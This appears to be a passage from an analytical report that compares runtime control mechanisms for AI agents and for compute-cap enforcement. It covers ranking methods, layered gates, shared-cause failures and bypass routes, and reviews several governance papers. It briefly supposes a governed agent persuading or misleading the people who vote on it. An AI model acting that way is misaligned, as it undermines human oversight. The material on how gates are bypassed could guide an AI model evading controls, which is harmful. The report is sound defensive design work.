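One mechanism dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Ranking by dominance is the safest method because nobody has to decide how much each criterion matters, but it can rank few of the mechanisms compared here. For example, neither a software check nor a blockchain dominates the other, because the software check is faster and the blockchain better resists a dishonest administrator.

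Dominance is more useful once the details are known. For example, if the company in Case A owns all the computers running a permissioned ledger, an ordinary database dominates that ledger, so the company could rule it out without debating how to weight the criteria.

Another approach is to set minimum requirements and exclude every mechanism that misses one. This prevents a mechanism from offsetting a fatal weakness with an irrelevant strength. However, the result can depend on how a limit is defined. The gate in *Auditable Agents* would meet a limit of 10 milliseconds on the median but fail the same limit on the 99th percentile. A buyer should therefore derive each limit from the harm a delay would cause.

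### Weighted sums

A weighted sum gives every mechanism a score for each criterion, multiplies it by the criterion's weight and adds the results:

*S* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

The weights *w* add up to 1. To include latency, somebody must first convert times into scores. Suppose the times run from 10 microseconds to 60 seconds and the scores from 10 down to 0. A linear scale and a logarithmic one convert a latency of *L* seconds as follows:

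linear score = 10 × (60 − *L*) / (60 − 0.00001)

logarithmic score = 10 × log(60/*L*) / log(60/0.00001)

On the linear scale, every mechanism that answers within a second scores at least 9.8, so most of them look equal. Each tenfold increase in delay lowers the score by about 1.5 points on the logarithmic scale.

The latencies and scores below are illustrative. "Resistance" means resistance to whoever runs the machines. The blockchain is a permissioned ledger with independent members.

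| Mechanism | Assumed latency | Latency, logarithmic | Latency, linear | Scalability | Resistance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware logic | 10 µs | 10.0 | 10.0 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Software check | 10 ms | 5.6 | 10.0 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| Enclave | 13 ms | 5.4 | 10.0 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Blockchain | 0.5 s | 3.1 | 9.9 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| Human review | 60 s | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

With equal weights and the logarithmic scale, hardware logic scores (10 + 8 + 8 + 3)/4, or about 7.3. If one criterion gets half the weight, the other three share the rest equally. The illustrative totals are then:

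| Mechanism | Logarithmic: equal weights | Half on latency | Half on evidence | Linear: equal weights | Half on latency | Half on evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware logic | **7.3** | **8.2** | 5.8 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 5.8 |
| Enclave | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.6 | **7.5** | **8.3** | 7.3 |
| Blockchain | 5.5 | 4.7 | **6.7** | 7.2 | 8.1 | **7.8** |
| Software check | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
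| Human review | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

Three mechanisms each come first in at least one column. With equal weights, changing only the scale moves first place from hardware logic to the enclave, even though the speed of both stays the same.

The right scale depends on how much a delay matters. A supplier who waits days for a payment gains nothing from saving half a second, so the linear scale is more accurate in Case A. The logarithmic scale makes more sense for a buyer who doesn't yet know whether the system can wait microseconds or minutes. The endpoints of the scale also affect the scores. If the slowest candidate were Ethereum at 16 minutes, a 60-second human review would score 9.4 on the linear scale instead of zero.

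A weighted sum can also rank an unusable option first. The ledger ranks first when evidence gets half the weight, even though its illustrative scalability score of 3 might mean that it cannot process the company's payments. Hardware logic gets 8 for resistance whether or not anyone can buy the device. A buyer should therefore rule out options that don't meet the minimum requirements before adding up scores.

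The enclave beats human review on all four criteria, so no choice of weights can put human review first. But none of these criteria measures the ability to notice something that nobody wrote a rule for, which is the main reason to employ reviewers.

### Why word scores do not add up

Many comparisons use words such as "low" and "high" instead of measurements. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* rates six places where a software gate could sit. A guard next to the model has low latency but weak visibility into tasks that pass through several agents. A gateway in front of the tools has moderate latency and moderate visibility. The paper does not add these ratings together, though readers might do so to pick an overall best option.

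Suppose the reader gives the best rating 3 points, the middle one 2 and the worst 1. The guard and the gateway then tie at 4. If the best rating gets 4 points instead, the guard wins by 5 to 4. If the middle one is then also raised to 3, the gateway wins by 6 to 5. All three scales keep the ratings in the same order, but the ratings don't measure how much better one is than another, so the winner depends on numbers the reader made up.

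Ansari ties each of the four feasibility ratings to a range on a standard nine-level scale of technical readiness, which helps people use the ratings consistently. "Needs research and development", for instance, means a plausible mechanism without a working prototype. But moving from that rating to "near-term" may take far more work than moving from "near-term" to "usable now", so averaging the ratings would still be a mistake.

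### The order in Case A

The company needs a gate that can handle 200 payments a second, apply a corrected supplier list within minutes and go into service now. Software checks meet all three requirements. Enclaves can also meet them if the company keeps the supplier list outside the measured program.

None of the other mechanisms works as the only control on payments. Neither Ethereum nor Fabric has been shown to handle the load, reviewing every payment would take thousands of people, and a fixed circuit cannot be updated when the list of suppliers changes.

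Of the two remaining options, software ranks first for a company that runs its own machines. An enclave would cost more, and a missed security update could stop all payments. It would protect the gate from administrators, but the company can divide their powers in other ways. If the company rented its machines from a provider it did not trust, this protection would matter more, and the enclave could rank first.

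Human review ranks low only when people have to review everything. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* argues that human approval is an action a governance mechanism can call for, rather than a mechanism in its own right. On that view, it makes little sense to ask whether reviewers are better than a policy engine, because the engine determines which payments they see.

### The order in Case B

To enforce the training cap, the gate must count the computation, stop the run and resist interference by the state that operates the data centre. It can be slow, because even an hour's delay allows very little extra computation relative to the cap. A mechanism that responds in microseconds therefore has no advantage over one that takes a minute.

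Hardware logic comes first in principle because only a circuit in or beside the chips could meet all these requirements. Enclaves come second because they can report which counting program is running but cannot stop work outside them. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* separates three things that people often treat as one: isolation of the program, proof of which program is running, and custody of the machine. In Case B, the party with custody is also the most likely attacker, so the same chip deserves a much lower score than in Case A.

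A shared ledger could record each state's allowance fairly, but it could not count what a state used or stop it from using more. Human reviewers inside the data centre would answer to the state, and the state could also order its administrators to change any ordinary software check. The method that ranked first in Case A therefore ranks at or near the bottom here.

The two rankings differ mainly because the operator wants the rule to hold in Case A but is the party bound by it in Case B. This changes the resistance scores themselves, so adjusting the weights cannot account for it. Ansari's advice for choosing a chip counter follows similar reasoning. Existing performance counters could serve domestic regulation in the near term, where cloud providers cooperate, but higher assurance needs a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure.

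No mechanism meets the requirements of Case B today. If a treaty had to start next year, hardware logic would fail the availability requirement, and the states could use inspectors and records to detect violations but could not block them.

### Which conclusions survive a change of weights

One way to test a ranking is to change a weight until the winner changes. In the illustrative example with logarithmic latency, suppose we vary the weight on evidence and split the rest equally among the other three criteria. Hardware logic wins when evidence gets less than 39% of the weight, the enclave wins from 39% to 47%, and the blockchain wins above that. Two reasonable people could easily disagree about that weight by ten percentage points, so none of these three is a safe overall winner.

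The enclave's lead over the software check is less sensitive to the weights. In the logarithmic example, if one criterion gains weight and the others share the rest equally, the lead disappears only when scalability has about two-thirds of the weight or latency about nine-tenths. However, the lead also depends on software's illustrative resistance score of 2, which assumes an untrustworthy operator. The company in Case A might reasonably give its own gate a 6 for resistance, and the lead would then depend on how much the company valued evidence.

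Uncertainty in the scores can affect the ranking as much as the weights do. In experiments, human reviewers refused between 14% and 76% of bad requests, depending on the task and the display. Human review could therefore score 1 or 8 on a ten-point scale, a bigger difference than most disagreements over weights would make.

The firmest conclusions come from the requirements and hold however the criteria are weighted. Having people review every payment in Case A is impractical, and a smart contract cannot count operations that nobody reports to it. An ordinary software check, however fast, is unsuitable as the only gate in Case B as long as the state bound by the cap can change the program.

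## What happens when mechanisms are combined

A company that finds no single mechanism good enough will probably combine several. How much a second mechanism adds depends on how the company connects it to the first and whether the same fault can defeat both.

### Gates that must all approve

If the company in Case A sends every payment through a software check that averages 10 milliseconds and then through a permissioned ledger that averages 300, the mean delay is 310 milliseconds. A faster software check would hardly change that. Tallam finds the same pattern within a single design, where deciding takes microseconds and the layers that carry out the decision account for most of the delay. If neither step depends on the other's result, the company could run both at the same time and cut the mean to about 300 milliseconds.

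When an action must pass through several mechanisms, the slowest one limits throughput. The test of Fabric stopped at 50 transactions a second, so the company could not count on more than that from the two mechanisms together.

Each added gate can also add delays, wrongly blocked payments and outages. If three gates each respond in time for 99% of payments, all three do so for about 97%. If one gate wrongly blocks one payment in 10,000 and another blocks one in 1,000, together they block up to 19,000 legitimate payments a day. The total is lower if both gates block the same odd-looking payments, but it can't fall below the 17,280 that the stricter gate blocks on its own. A gate that fails closed and is down 0.1% of the time holds up about 17,280 payments a day, and three such gates hold up about 52,000.

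*KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes an open-source system that combines gates in this way. The first layer checks the caller's identity and role, the second checks the action against company policy, and the third checks whether the user may use that tool. An agent may do only what all three layers allow. Customers can only tighten the system's default rules, so in Case A a subsidiary could lower a spending limit but not raise it. This design prevents a lax rule in one layer from overriding a stricter rule in another, but it also means that later layers cannot correct a rule that is too strict.

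Quadri built the system and reports about 1,800 operations a second with 20 programs working at once. That looks ample for Case A, although a payment might need several operations. KYA's core runs in the same process as the agent, so harmful code in that process might defeat the second and third layers together.

### Shared causes and open routes

Suppose two gates each miss one attack in ten. If their failures are independent, both miss one in a hundred. Now add a shared cause that defeats both gates 5% of the time, such as a stolen administrator account that controls them both. The chance that an attack gets past both is then:

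*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*²

Here *c* is the chance of the shared cause and *p* is each gate's miss rate when that cause is absent. With *c* at 5% and *p* at 10%, *P* is 5.95%, about six times the figure for independent gates. A third gate with the same weakness would lower *P* only to 5.1%. Halving *c* would lower it to 3.5%, so the company may gain more from giving its two gates different administrators than from buying a third.

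If one route bypasses both gates, adding the second gate makes no difference against a deliberate attacker, who will use that route. The second gate still helps against accidental violations. If 2% of them bypass both gates, adding a second independent gate reduces the share that gets through from 11.8% to 3.0%.

Each gate therefore needs to withhold something that the action requires. *A Framework for Execution-Time AI Governance*, a proposal on the European Commission's discussion site Futurium, suggests decryption keys and release tokens as well as signing keys. With two gates, the bank in Case A would have to require a signature from each. If either signature were enough, an attacker would need to fool only one gate. With the miss rates above and independent failures, 19% of attacks would then succeed, more than with a single gate.

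A spare copy of a gate can take over during an outage, but it isn't an extra layer, because it applies the same rule and makes the same mistakes. A faulty update could also stop both copies at once.

### Slow loops and fast loops

Some mechanisms are too slow to judge each action but well suited to deciding what an AI agent may do over the next week. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) describes a design that combines a slow loop with a fast one. In the slow loop, people decide whether an agent may operate and how much computation it may use. In the fast loop, the chip checks each inference (each run of the model to produce an output) against that budget.

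The slow loop starts with a fixed period in which people affected by the agent pay to support it or to oppose it. The mechanism adds up each side's contributions as follows:

*S* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

Five supporters who pay 4 units each give a score of (5 × 2)² = 100. One opponent who pays 36 gives a score of 36. The supporters score higher although they paid only 20 units in total, because the formula favours a broad group over a rich individual. The agent may start only if the supporters' score reaches a minimum and exceeds the opponents' score by a set margin. It needs a smaller margin to keep running, so that it doesn't switch on and off when opinion is close.

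A larger lead brings a larger computing budget, up to a safety ceiling that outside experts set and contributions cannot raise. The authority then signs a licence that specifies the model, budget, dates and policy. The chip applies the licence through offline licensing, so a network failure or a slow committee doesn't delay individual outputs.

As with other offline licences, withdrawing permission has no effect until the licence expires. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) instead describes a kill switch that is checked before every action. The switch takes effect at the agent's next action, but every action has to wait for the check. An agent that can do serious harm within an hour needs either this kind of switch or very short licences.

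Chandra and colleagues present a formal model with proofs but have not built a system. Their main theorem assumes that participants know one another's preferences. The scoring also requires someone to verify that each contributor is a different person. If the opponent in the example could pose as nine people paying 4 units each, the opposing score would rise from 36 to 324 without the opponent paying more. The governed agent might also persuade or mislead the people who vote on it, and Chandra and colleagues call this the central open problem.

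Since a chip cannot judge harm, the design leaves that judgment to an audit or a court-like process. Whoever holds the licence-signing key has the real authority, however people vote. The voting scheme suits an agent that allocates a town's electricity, for example, because the affected people are known and most mistakes are reversible. Chandra and colleagues exclude catastrophic harm, so the scheme would not suit the treaty in Case B. The separation of slow and fast loops would still suit it.

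### Constrained generation inside an enclave

Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV), Sharma's enclave design, combines four methods that address different weaknesses. The first is constrained generation. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, choosing among many candidates by probability. EHV turns a policy into a map of permitted sequences and sets the probability of every forbidden continuation to zero. In Sharma's example, regulators halve the maximum dose of a cancer drug from 1.5 to 0.75 milligrams per square metre of body surface, and the model then cannot write a dose above 0.75.

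The second is an enclave, which protects this filter from the machine's operator. According to Sharma, one remote attestation takes 200 milliseconds or more, which is too slow to repeat for every output. EHV therefore attests once a minute and makes only a quick comparison in between. In Case A, one attestation would cover 12,000 payments and add about 17 microseconds to each.

In the third method, each signed update records which updates it follows, so the machines can put updates in order without synchronised clocks and eventually reach the same policy.

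The fourth is a bounded formal check, in which a program explored every reachable state of a small model of the system, with three possible actions and up to five versions of the policy. It found 324 distinct states, and the system did not allow a forbidden action in any of them. Sharma defends the use of such a small model by arguing that most design errors already appear in small cases. But the check did not cover several agents acting at once or realistic conflicts between policy updates, and the code could still contain errors even if the model is correct.

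Parts of the combination can also fail together, because the same enclave verifies policy updates, merges them and filters the model's output. Sharma acknowledges that one successful attack inside the enclave would compromise both the merging and the filtering. The keys for signing policies and the program that verifies the records stay outside, which should stop an intruder from issuing new policies. But the outside auditor relies on records that the enclave signs, so a compromised enclave could presumably sign false ones.

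Sharma is also inconsistent about where the filter runs. One passage puts the filter in the enclave's memory, but another puts the final step on the accelerator, which the architecture diagram labels as untrusted. If the operator controls the accelerator, the second arrangement may let the operator skip the filter.

Sharma wrote the formal specification and a proof of concept but measured no speeds, so the complete system is still mostly theoretical. Even if it works as intended, it can enforce only the rules expressed in the policy map. For example, a permitted dose may be dangerous in combination with another drug, but EHV would record it as compliant if the map didn't cover that interaction.

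### What the 238 milliseconds in Aegis measured

Several unrelated systems are called Aegis. The Aegis Protocol, by Adapala and Alugubelly, is the simulated design that uses zero-knowledge proofs. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes an AEGIS for supercomputers that checks whether an agent's actions fit the job it is authorised to do. Mazzocchetti's *Cryptographic Runtime Governance for Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) describes the one with a reported median of 238 milliseconds.

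Mazzocchetti's system seals a policy when the agent first starts and ties it to the hardware's identity and the founder's key. One component checks each proposed action, a second controls the exit that every action must pass through, and a third keeps the log. Changing the policy requires group approval and a new seal.

The 238-millisecond figure measures the system's response to tampering, not the time for an ordinary decision. In 100 trials, Mazzocchetti altered the hash of the active policy and timed how long the system took to respond. The exact end point is unclear because Mazzocchetti defines the measure as the time from the mismatch to the result of verification, but the description of the experiment also includes the shutdown that follows.

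The relevant figure for normal operation is the median of 9.4 milliseconds that the system added to each published action. At 200 payments a second, that delay would keep about two checkers busy. Using 238 milliseconds instead would wrongly raise the estimate to 48.

Mazzocchetti also compared an agent under Aegis with one that had no gate. The agent under Aegis stayed within policy in 98.2% of test episodes, compared with 65.7% for the ungated agent. An ordinary policy engine might have achieved much of that improvement, but the experiment did not include one. The agent under Aegis also broke policy in 1.8% of episodes, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the system makes forbidden actions impossible to execute.

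Mazzocchetti's paper is also inconsistent about when the system locks down. In the pseudocode, any rejected action triggers a lockdown, but in the description of the experiment, only tampering does. Under the pseudocode's rule, one badly typed invoice in Case A could stop every payment. Unlike EHV, this Aegis is a working system with measured speeds. But Mazzocchetti owns intellectual property in it, all the reported tests were internal, and the full source code is not available.

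### The cost of extra layers

The objection to layers is that each one adds code, settings and staff that can fail. Oswal and Cadeddu list the drawbacks of their own design: every request waits for the gate, each agent needs a companion program to handle its identity, and an outage causes actions to be refused. They report no measured results, although four of the design's five functions are running in private pilots.

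They also argue that combining mechanisms carelessly makes things worse, because a system that merges functions such as the log and the gate inherits the worst failure of each. Their system logs any action that its rules don't recognise. An agent that is refused may retry thousands of times, so a log with one entry per attempt could fill up and fail. If that log were part of the gate, the failure could also stop legitimate work. They therefore keep the two separate and store one entry per type of action, so retries don't add entries.

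Layers can also blur responsibility. The engine's author may leave a difficult case to the reviewers, who may assume that the engine has already checked it. Suppose a single gate misses 10% of attacks, and adding a second makes both teams careless. If the gates fail independently, the pair does worse than the original gate only when each misses more than about 32%. Anthropic's testers missed 86% of dangerous commands, so a company should not assume that its reviewers will miss fewer than 32%. It can measure each layer's miss rate by testing that layer alone, with no real money at risk, and can make one named person answerable for each result.

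Combining mechanisms is most useful when different people run them and different faults defeat them. Oswal and Cadeddu observe that checks inside an agent's own process usually don't meet these conditions, because the same team changes the agent and its checks in the same release and under the same pressure. Two small gates with separate owners are usually worth the extra delay. A second gate from the same supplier, under the same administrator, may cost nearly as much as an independent one but add little protection.

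### A design for Case A

The company can let managers set the rules in a slow loop and let software apply them in a fast one:

| Job | Mechanism | Whom the company still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Set the supplier list and limits | Two managers sign each version | Both managers, and whoever confirmed the account numbers |
| Judge every payment | A policy engine on a separate machine | The author of the rules |
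| Judge large or unusual payments | A reviewer who did not assign the task | The reviewer's attention and honesty |
| Make the approval binding | The bank checks the signatures, the signed list and its own daily totals | The bank |
| Keep evidence | A chained log whose latest hash goes to an auditor every minute | The program that writes the log, and the auditor |

If the bank's check takes about as long as the engine's 8.3 milliseconds, an ordinary payment waits roughly 17 milliseconds. If the bank's check and the engine each wrongly block one payment in 10,000, staff must resolve up to 3,456 blocked payments a day, and the company should budget for that work. Spare engines would reduce outages.

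For large payments, the bank should require the reviewer's signature as well as the engine's. Otherwise, an intruder who controlled the engine could skip the review. The company could also add a layer like the one in *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), which works alongside an ordinary policy engine and checks the evidence behind an action. A payment with no delivery record would then go to a reviewer even if the account and amount were acceptable.

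If a thief takes over the engine's administrator account, they can make the engine sign orders, but the bank still refuses payments to unlisted accounts and anything above €50,000 a day per supplier. The thief could still overpay genuine suppliers, but the company would have a good chance of recovering that money.

A false entry in the supplier list is more dangerous, because the engine and the bank rely on the same list. If a dishonest employee gets a relative's account signed into it, both will approve payments of up to €50,000 a day until somebody notices. Calling the supplier before the managers sign, using a number from the original contract, would probably help more than a third automated check.

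This design needs no blockchain. It needs an enclave only if the company does not trust the provider that runs its machines.

### A design for Case B

The treaty's members can also separate slow decisions from fast ones, but they need different mechanisms:

| Job | Mechanism | Whom the states still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Set the cap and issue allowances | A council of states and a ledger that they run jointly | Enough members to act honestly |
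| Count operations and stop the run | Compute governors and guarantee processors | The chip designers, the factories and the holders of the licence keys |
| Confirm which counting program is running | Remote attestation | The manufacturers that certify the chips |
| Find computation outside the system | Inspectors, power meters, and factory and sales records | The inspectors, and the states that admit them |

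The ledger should subtract the operations each licence permits from a run's allowance before the chips receive the licence. If the allowance is 10²⁵ operations and the run uses 10,000 chips, eleven daily licences would use about 9.5 × 10²⁴. The twelfth could then cover only the remaining 5 × 10²³, a little over half a normal day's work. The run cannot exceed its allowance if the governors work and every chip in the run has one.

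Much of this design may depend on one chipmaker. If there is a 5% chance that a hidden flaw defeats the governor, the counter and the attestation together, adding another circuit from the same maker would not reduce it. Inspectors who measured power use with their own instruments and caught 80% of violations would reduce the chance of an unnoticed violation from this cause to 1%. They would detect the violation without stopping it, but they would be more useful than another circuit because they do not rely on the chipmaker.

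*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) compares hardware, software, institutions and legal liability against five threats and concludes that none of the four can deal with all five threats alone. This is a policy argument, and Gomes tested none of the combinations. One case Gomes cites shows why inspectors must look beyond declared data centres. The US Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia accelerators in about seven months. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, more than half the number in Case B.

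The states could set up the council, the ledger and the inspections first, because the governors and guarantee processors still need years of development. Before those chips are in place, a state refused a licence could keep training until inspectors noticed and the other members persuaded it to stop.
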